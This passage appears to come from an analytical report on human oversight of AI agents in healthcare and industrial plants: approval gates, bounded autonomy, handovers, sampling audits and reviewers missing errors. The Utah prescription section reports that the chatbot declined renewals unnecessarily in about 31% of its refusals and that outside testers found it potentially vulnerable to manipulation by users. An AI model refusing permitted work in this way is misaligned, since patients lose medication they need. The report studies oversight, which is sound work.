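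The reviewers did fix some problems. g-AMIE sometimes invented or misremembered details, about as often as the human interviewers did. In one case it overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so listed an inflamed gallbladder as a less likely diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers were consistently able to correct invented details. Reviewers also improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, but tended to make its choice of tests worse. Many other edits only shortened notes that were too long.

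Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good draft looks like. Across the three groups, reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important edit. Raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. With so much disagreement among experienced physicians, it is hard to say how many of the 13 lower scores reflect real harm to the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues gave reviewers only general instructions, so training them for the task would probably help.

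Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation took in an earlier AMIE study. This is a rough estimate because different physicians took part in the two studies. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human interviewers, probably because its notes were wordier. In interviews afterwards, they described reviewing and editing as hard work. They could choose only between sending a message and booking a follow-up, and they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

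### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) next tested AMIE with real patients, 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. AMIE then told the patient about possible diagnoses, with a disclaimer that these were ideas to discuss with a clinician. Unlike in the earlier simulation, a physician did not have to approve this information first.

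For safety, a physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it, but none needed to. By the rule of thumb for zero events, 100 chats without a stop are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors commented three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a patient's past operation as a future one. They also spoke with every patient after the chat, so they could still correct any mistake that had not justified stopping it.

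Live supervision made sense for a first test, but it required a physician to be present throughout every chat. That gave up the main advantage of g-AMIE's design, which lets the physician review the case later.

Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. That diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases analysed and at the top in 55. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate their plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

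The accuracy figure may slightly overstate AMIE's performance. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test. But these cases may have been easier, and AMIE had to work without examining the patients.

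Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, which the researchers kept for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians would have caught the impractical ones. Clinicians also have to read an agent's work before they can catch its mistakes, and in 16 of 60 completed surveys, the clinician had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. Staff sent these documents by email because AMIE was not part of the clinic's record system. A real approval step would at least hold the action back until someone opened the draft.

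Vedadi and colleagues describe other services in which doctors check the AI's work at different points. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot takes the patient's history, and a physician must review every prescription before it goes out. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. Reviewing a reply after it is sent is a weaker safeguard than reviewing it before, because the patient may act on a mistake before the doctor reads it.

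### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors catch errors in AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

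On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so *c* was about one-third. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, so none of the four can have been much easier to find than the others. Only one physician dealt with all four. Medical Economics reports that the rest each sent at least one reply containing an error.

In a survey, 90% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A clinic that judged its approval step by this survey would have concluded that the step was working well.

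If physicians catch one-third of the faulty drafts and the agent gets 5% of its drafts wrong, review reduces errors only when physicians spoil fewer than about 1.8% of the correct drafts. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the limit is about 0.3%. The study doesn't show whether physicians would stay below these limits, because it mainly measured whether they fixed the faulty drafts. It was also small and used invented patients. A doctor who has known a patient for years might notice that a reply doesn't fit. But 22% of the study's drafts were faulty, and doctors who met errors less often might catch even fewer.

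*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In pilots in working clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The drafts were generally longer than replies that clinicians wrote themselves.

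A Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between primary care physicians and more than 10,000 patients points to likely reasons. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that AI drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) adds that the drafts often missed clinical context.

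The Dartmouth researchers scored drafts by how closely they matched what physicians had written. This is a reasonable estimate of how much editing a physician would want to do, but it doesn't measure quality, since a draft can differ from the physician's reply and be better. The missing follow-up questions are more worrying than the length. A reviewer can see that a reply is too long, but to notice a missing question she has to think through the patient's problem herself, and the draft was supposed to save her that work.

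### AI scribes and the visit note

AI scribes are a much more widely used example of drafting for approval. A scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. Two randomised trials have measured how much time this saves.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX scribe, use the Nabla scribe, or work as usual. The trial covered 72,000 patient encounters, and physicians with Nabla reduced their documentation time by nearly 10% compared with those working as usual, according to 24x7. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both scribes improved physicians' well-being scores and that DAX also reduced their task load.

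UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* cautions that the trial took place at one academic centre over a short period. (Staff drafted that press release with help from Anthropic's Claude, and then they and the researchers reviewed and edited it, so the release went through an approval gate too.)

The other trial gave clinicians access to a scribe at different times, in random order, and compared their work before and after. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians spent about 22 minutes less a day on documentation, with no loss of note quality, and felt less exhausted by their work.

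In a post that OncoDaily republished, Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, put the savings across both trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. He thinks some of these figures may be too high because of how the record system logs time. He warns that health systems may be disappointed if they expect scribes to pay for themselves through extra appointments.

Studies without random assignment found savings of a similar size. One compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US academic institutions with colleagues who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department. Clinicians who choose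 to use a scribe may differ from those who don't, so the randomised trials are the better guide. *Beyond Time Saved* describes the effect as apparently real but variable, and most of the studies behind it as low quality.

A saving of 20 minutes a day seems too small to explain all of the reported improvement in burnout. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, a senior researcher on the five-institution study, makes the same point. Clinicians may value being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard more than the time saved.

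There is less evidence on errors in the notes, and it is harder to interpret. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews several comparisons. In 710 emergency visits, notes from an AI scribe scored about as well as those from human scribes for adults, but worse for children, and physicians had to add more text themselves. In a crossover trial with 18 emergency physicians, notes from the AI scribe DAX scored 39 on a standard quality scale, and notes from its rival Abridge scored 36.5. In another study, notes became shorter with AI, which could mean that they were more efficient or that something was missing.

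These scores don't measure how many errors the drafts contained or how many remained after the clinician signed. A clear, well-organised note can still state the wrong dose. To measure *c*, researchers would have to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note.

Some errors in an AI scribe's notes are easy to catch. Cardiologists working in Dutch report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. In another patient's note, it replaced the heart drug nebivolol with a statement that the patient was having no fun. They also caught a line advising the patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described past cancer treatment. A cardiologist will notice any of these errors, but she could easily miss a plausible drug at the wrong dose.

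A scribe's draft is easier to review than g-AMIE's in one respect, because the clinician reviewing it was in the room and can compare it with what she remembers. g-AMIE's reviewer had to search a transcript of a conversation she never heard. The scribe's clinician loses much of this advantage if she leaves her notes until the evening, after seeing twenty other patients.

### From author to reviewer

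The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a change in the clinician's role from "decision-maker to AI reviewer". Clinicians who once wrote notes or reached diagnoses themselves now accept, reject or revise what software has produced, acting as the "final filter". AHRQ points out that this assumes people review effectively and consistently, which isn't always true.

A doctor who writes a note may also remember the patient better at the next visit than one who approved a draft. AHRQ cites the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. If approving drafts does weaken recall, doctors could later spend some of the time a scribe saves rereading the record.

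Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected agents to take over routine administrative work but also to create new monitoring and verification work. They also saw an imbalance, because software would perform the tasks while they remained responsible for the consequences. They were describing what they expected from greater autonomy, so the interviews are better evidence of what professionals worry about than of how their work has changed.

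Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in the *PLOS Digital Health* opinion piece *From digital servitude to AI residents*, propose an "AI Resident", an agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review. The work follows set protocols, and each item links back to its source. The agent is meant to remedy "digital servitude", their term for the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented computer systems and repetitive digital tasks.

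Zhuang and colleagues also want "cognitive friction" at high-risk points, meaning that the system deliberately makes the clinician stop and think. For example, an agent might ask her to enter the dose of a dangerous drug herself instead of clicking to confirm it. Friction should help clinicians catch more of the agent's errors, but it takes time, and they would soon resent it if every routine letter required it. Saving it for dangerous steps is sensible because catching an error there prevents the most harm.

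The proposal is less clear about whether a clinician must approve ordinary, low-risk work. Zhuang and colleagues describe the clinician as reviewing packages, which suggests an approval gate, but they also call for human-on-the-loop supervision, which normally has none. The choice matters because case-by-case review is least likely to be worth the time when the work is low-risk and the agent is accurate. If a protocol produces very few errors and those errors do little harm, a hospital might do better to check a sample and use the saved time to review riskier drafts.

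The emphasis on routine work matches current practice. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) found in *AI agents in clinical practice* that early deployments of medical agents were concentrated in administrative workflows, and that clinical uses are now expanding quickly.

### Work orders and setpoints

The same arithmetic applies to a plant, although the clinical results don't measure how well its own staff would review drafts. Maintenance work orders suit an approval gate fairly well because a planner usually has hours or days to check an order, can send someone to look at the equipment, and can cancel the order before work starts. A draft could name the wrong one of two identical pumps, or leave out the step of isolating the pump before work starts. The missing step is probably harder to notice, as with the missing questions in replies to patients.

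A setpoint change is more difficult because the process keeps changing while the draft waits. If an agent calculates a new temperature from readings at 10:00 and the operator approves it at 10:12, the change may no longer suit the conditions. The draft should expire after a set time, or the agent should recalculate it when the readings move outside a stated range. The plant also needs a default for when nobody responds. Leaving the setpoint alone is usually the natural choice, but it can be unsafe if the agent proposed the change because the process was drifting towards a limit.

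Reviewing could also take up a large part of an operator's shift. If an agent proposes 60 changes in 12 hours and each takes two minutes to check, the operator spends two hours reviewing. The proposals may well arrive in clusters when the plant is unstable and the operator has the least time to review them. Imubit's advice to check every suggested setpoint is sound, but operators need enough time during the shift to follow it.

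A plant could measure its reviewers' catch rate on a training simulator before relying on them. Trainers would mix faulty drafts with correct ones, without telling operators how many were faulty, and count the errors the operators caught and the correct drafts they spoiled. It would take about 100 reviews of faulty drafts to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points, and several hundred reviews of correct drafts to roughly estimate a spoiling rate near 1%. Several operators could share the reviews over a few training days, as long as errors in some sessions were as rare as they would be in the control room.

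## Agents that act within limits under supervision

An AI system at Google first recommended how to run the cooling equipment in its data centres. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out and asked whether the system could save the same energy without their help. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres while operators supervised. This is bounded autonomy, in which a system acts within preset limits instead of seeking consent for each action. Operators no longer have to review every proposed action, but they also lose the chance to stop a bad one before it takes effect. Safety then depends on the limits, and on whether someone can take over in time when the limits aren't enough.

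### From recommendations to direct control at Google

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system for cooling its data centres. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and the system picks the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. It sends the instructions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

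In the 2016 advisory version, operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They told Google that they had learned from the system, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less, but they complained about the effort and supervision it required. An approval gate would have removed the manual work, but operators would still have had to review each proposal. At one proposal every five minutes, an operator would have 144 to review in a 12-hour shift.

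Reported savings were smaller under direct control than under the advisory system. MIT Technology Review (2018) puts the advisory system's savings at around 40% of cooling energy, while Gamble and Gao report about 30% on average under direct control, up from 12% at launch. Google had kept the new system within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. The ten-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much the limits reduced savings, because the two figures may come from different sites and periods. All the figures are Google's own.

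### The parts of a bounded system

Suppose the coker at Port Arthur had an agent that could cut steam to less critical equipment by itself. Engineers would first list the valves it may move and the equipment that may lose steam. They would then set hard limits on how far and how fast it may move the valves, whatever it calculates. A rule that allows a 5% cut every ten minutes allows a cut of about 26% in an hour, so the agent also needs a limit on the total cut.

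A separate, simpler program should enforce the limits, as Google's local control system does. If the agent checks its own limits, one software fault can both cause a bad action and prevent the check from blocking it. Even a separate program can fail if it reads the same broken pressure sensor as the agent. The plant's independent shutdown system has its own sensors, so it can still shut the plant down in that case.

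Monitoring has to cover both the process and the agent. Google's system continuously checks for violated constraints and for a lost connection between the cloud and the data centre. It also estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the low-confidence ones.

The coker's agent would also need an escalation rule for when it must stop and call a person. Sensible triggers would include readings outside the range in its training data and reaching a hard limit.

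Handover is the transfer of control away from the agent. When Google's operators exit AI control, or the system violates a constraint, conventional rules take over gradually to avoid an abrupt change. This is much easier for the operators than running the equipment by hand. If an agent does something no conventional controller can do, this fallback isn't available, and the operator has to be ready to do the job manually.

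### Bainbridge's ironies

Concern about that operator is much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating industrial processes can make human operators' problems worse. Designers who see operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave them the tasks that they can't automate. Operators usually end up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

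Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens on a display. An alarm is therefore needed, but someone still has to notice when it fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the automation's decisions is even harder. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, but then they ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Google's operators face this problem because their system chooses among billions of possible actions.

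Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use and detailed knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time. She is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

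Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a heater slowly loses efficiency, a controller keeps the temperature on target by opening the fuel valve further. The temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open, then falls because the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to monitor unusual movements in the variables they control. An agent's supervisor should therefore see how much the agent is correcting to stay on target, as well as whether it is on target.

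Her remedies depend on how fast the failure develops and how much it costs to stop the plant. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get little practice at work.

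### A handover that comes too late

A handover from an agent to an operator can leave little time to act. In an invented example, a plant will trip, or shut itself down, 12 minutes after a fault begins unless someone corrects it. The agent tries its own remedies first, and the operator then needs six minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.

| Agent hands over | Operator has acted | Result |
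|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | Minute 9 | Three minutes to spare |
| Minute 6 | Minute 12 | No margin |
| Minute 7 | Minute 13 | Plant has already tripped |

If the trip comes at time *T* and the operator needs time *r* to respond, the agent must hand over control by *T* − *r*. For example, if the trip comes at minute 12 and the operator needs more than five minutes, a handover at minute 7 is too late.

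Six minutes may also be too short. If it is the median, half of all handovers will take longer. If nine in ten operators can act within nine minutes, allowing that much time moves the deadline to minute 3. For two of the three faults in the simulated formaldehyde plant, participants without AI advice took more than four minutes on average just to switch the affected control to manual.

The agent could warn the operator before it gives up. If it alerts her at minute 1 and keeps working, she can diagnose the fault and be ready to act by minute 7. But if the agent can fix 19 faults out of 20 by itself, she will get 20 alerts for every fault she has to fix, and may start to ignore them.

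The agent's attempts can change the deadline. Reducing the feed might postpone the trip to minute 20, while moving the wrong valve might bring it forward to minute 9. The operator therefore needs a list of everything the agent has changed, or she will be diagnosing a process whose behavior no longer matches the original fault.

### More automation and worse recovery

Bainbridge's argument suggests that automation helps while it works and makes recovery harder when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which supported the idea. Each study compared different degrees of automation. The degree rises as automation takes over more of a task, or moves from gathering and analysing information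 to choosing an action and carrying it out.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. With more automation, performance was better in routine operation (0.51) but worse when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29).

The trade-off was steeper in the six studies that compared automation that analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although six studies are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. For the coker, the first kind of automation would forecast a fall in steam pressure, and the second would also recommend which equipment should lose steam. Some of the harm to recovery may therefore begin when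 automation gives advice, well before an agent acts by itself.

Most of the participants were students, so the effect may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

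Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the failure was in a plant valve and the automation, which guided operators through procedures, kept working throughout. They add that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. The valve argument is convincing, because automation that works correctly during a plant fault should help. But researchers are then left without good evidence on how experts cope when the automation itself fails.

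Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also found benefits in a complex control task. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people when automation was at its highest level. A plant considering an agent should test equipment failures and agent failures separately. On a simulator, trainers could break a pump while the agent works normally, then give the agent a false sensor reading and see whether the operator notices.

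### Four years on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used AI to control a distillation column at its Yokkaichi plant for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The company chose this job because conventional controllers had not managed it, and did not change controllers that already worked well.

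The companies expanded the AI's authority in stages. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then took direct control, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and safety systems still active. Operators could stop it and return to conventional control.

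According to Sakura, the AI ran for 840 hours from 17 January to 21 February 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned him during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

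The calls suggest that some operators did not feel free to stop the AI on their own authority. The lack of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence of their confidence in it, although it evidently kept the column stable. Bainbridge described the opposite problem at a plant where operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. In both plants, the operators' use of the override depended partly on their managers.

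Yokogawa (2023), a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level. This figure does not describe the whole plant's steam use. The AI also coped with changes of about 40°C in outdoor temperature over the year, and the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Sakura says there have been no problems related to the model since.

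ENEOS, the refining company in the same group, has developed separate systems with the AI company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. ENEOS (2023) reports that one has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, after a successful two-day trial announced in 2021 and repeated tests in which it adjusted nine valves at once. The other has run a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. According to ENEOS (2024), the unit has 930 sensors, and the AI tracks 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves, including when the refinery switches crude oils.

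ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as in regular operation and more stable and efficient than manual control. The announcements don't quantify the improvement or report how often operators stepped in. ENEOS wants the systems to reduce its dependence on technicians' varying skill as experienced operators become scarcer. Bainbridge's concern applies here because today's supervisors learned the process by running it, and their successors may not get that experience.

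### The Borouge pilot

Before the pilot, Bailey reported in *Borouge and Honeywell join forces to demonstrate AI-powered autonomous operations* that Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge planned an AI-driven control room for Borouge's Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi, designed for "full-scale, real-time operation". The companies ran trials in 2025 and announced in January 2026 that they had completed a proof of concept in a live plant.

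The pilot was much narrower than a whole control room. In ManufacturingTomorrow's *Why 2026 Will Redefine Manufacturing Autonomy*, Honeywell executive Rahul Negi says it could operate a furnace and gas redistillation unit without human intervention in specific failure scenarios, within defined safety limits. This would still be a considerable step, because handling faults in a live plant is harder than issuing forecasts.

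*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the results indicate "the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These figures are the companies' estimates of what the technology could achieve, not gains measured in the pilot.

A pilot could hardly have measured the reduction in downtime. If a unit is down for 15 days a year, a 20% reduction saves three days. Most of those 15 days may come from one or two long outages, so a year-long trial is too short to distinguish such a saving from luck. To judge the technology, an outside evaluator would need to know how many faults occurred, how many the agent handled, how often operators intervened and what baseline the companies used.

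Honeywell has since turned the technology into a product called Experion Cognition. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* reports that in several pilots the product made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. Honeywell expects it to let each operator take on more responsibilities and help less experienced operators run plants. Both changes could mean that operators need longer to take over, which would offset some of the extra warning time.

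### Utah's prescription renewals

In Doctronic's pilot in Utah, a chatbot can renew prescriptions within set limits. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The pilot covers about 190 drugs.

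Accounts differ on how physician review will taper off. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and that Doctronic will then check a random 10%. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Healthesystems gives the same patient numbers and adds that pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

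Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors in the loop, seven months after its January 2026 launch. It had not yet reached bounded autonomy. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

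Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. Of those 720, the first physician would question about 65, and about 22 would seem appropriate to neither physician given the information available. The AI would decline the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is somewhat too favorable to the system because only objections got a second opinion. A second physician could overturn a mistaken objection but not a mistaken approval. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Even so, 91% is well below the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic claimed at launch, according to Fortune. The two figures may measure different things, but the pilot's 91% is more relevant to renewals in Utah.

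Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That change should reduce the 87 unnecessary refusals but could increase the 22 doubtful approvals. It would also make the first phase's results less informative about the system that later works alone.

About three months after launch, Utah's AI office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In analyses it gave to the office, Doctronic rated the disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation by users. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the pilot as it stood, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of the AI on its own, because a physician was authorising every request.

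In spring 2026, members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the program to stop. The board's head, the family physician Alan Smith, pointed out that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances often change within six months. A valid prescription in a database can't show whether either has happened. The chatbot can ask about new symptoms, but a patient may not recognise a warning sign or think it worth mentioning. Utah has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

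Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Running the AI silently while doctors renewed prescriptions as usual could have supplied much of that data without risk to patients.

### What 250 clean cases can show

As the Utah example showed earlier, 250 clean cases still allow a true rate of serious errors of up to about 1.2%. That limit comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

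(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. At a rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it. If reviewers found one serious error in the 250, the limit would rise to about 1.9%.

The disagreement over what Utah counts therefore matters a lot. If Utah counts 250 clean renewals in each category of medication, the 1.2% limit applies to each category. If it counts 250 patients in total, across about 190 drugs, many drugs would appear only once or twice. Even if ten of those patients took blood thinners and all ten renewals were clean, the rate of serious errors for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

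The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians did with faulty AI-drafted replies, 250 cases with no detected serious errors are consistent with a true serious-error rate as high as 3.6%.

Assuming that tests are independent is a bigger problem in plants. The 35-day run at Yokkaichi contained 3,360 quarter-hours, and the rule would give an upper limit of about 0.09% on the failure rate in each. But consecutive quarter-hours share much the same weather, feed and equipment, so they amount to far fewer than 3,360 independent tests. If a serious disturbance happens five times a year, four years provide only 20 tests. The AI could handle all 20 and still have a failure rate of up to 14% in such disturbances.

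### What sampling audits can find

Once an agent works alone, reviewers can check a random sample of its decisions afterwards. The table shows what reviewers would probably find by auditing 10% of 10,000 renewals, both if they recognise every serious error they see and if they recognise only a third of them.

| Serious errors in 10,000 renewals | Chance of finding none, perfect reviewers | Chance of finding none, reviewers who catch a third |
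|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 84% |
| 10 | 35% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 3% |

The audit is good at detecting common errors but will often miss rare ones. Repeated audits can show whether the error rate is rising, but they are slow to catch a new fault. If a software update starts producing wrong renewals for one drug, 29 of them must go out before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes one. If reviewers catch a third of the errors in the sample, it takes 89 wrong renewals to have the same chance of finding one.

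An audit finds a prescription error after it has been made, but may still prevent harm. A patient with a 90-day supply may have taken only a few tablets when the clinic phones. The clinic should then look for every other patient whose renewal could have the same fault, because a 10% sample misses about nine such cases for each one it includes.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers spend most of their time on low-risk drugs. If blood thinners account for 200 of the 10,000 renewals, a 10% sample includes about 20 of them. Reviewing all 200 would add only 180 reviews to the original 1,000. Auditors should also check refusals, because a patient who is refused a renewal may stop taking a drug she needs.

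Reviewers who read only the chatbot's record can't find an ulcer that the patient never mentioned. They would have to phone some patients or compare renewals with later hospital admissions.

In a plant, it makes more sense to review every disturbance, override and occasion when the agent reached a limit than a random sample of valve movements, which would consist mostly of routine adjustments. Auditors should also ask operators about times they wanted to stop the agent but didn't, because the phone calls at Yokkaichi would not have appeared in a log of manual takeovers.

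## Missed errors and lost skills

Approval gates, supervision and audits only work if someone recognises the agent's mistakes, and qualified people often don't. For example, the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. Researchers have studied this failure by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. They have also begun to study whether clinicians who get used to AI gradually become worse at working without it.

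### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning. In the heart failure clinic, a cardiologist who approves an excessive dose on the assistant's advice makes an error of commission. If she overlooks a rising potassium level because the assistant didn't mention it, she makes an error of omission.

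Errors of commission also happen in ordinary care. The commentary *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they prescribed unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The commentary also cites a study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

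An approval gate does little to prevent errors of omission, because the doctor's screen doesn't show an order that the agent should have drafted but didn't.

### Why qualified people miss mistakes

When errors are rare, checking feels pointless. A doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day from an agent with a 1% error rate will come across a mistake about once every two days, and the other 99 or so drafts she checks in that time will have none. Checking also takes time away from the next patient or alarm, so it is easy to skip on a busy day.

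Language models make errors harder to catch because they write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that a clinician can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why AI has helped more with reading images than with open-ended diagnosis.

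Some reviewers also have no independent information to check the AI's output against. In the heart failure trial, for example, the cardiologist had only the same typed readings as the assistant.

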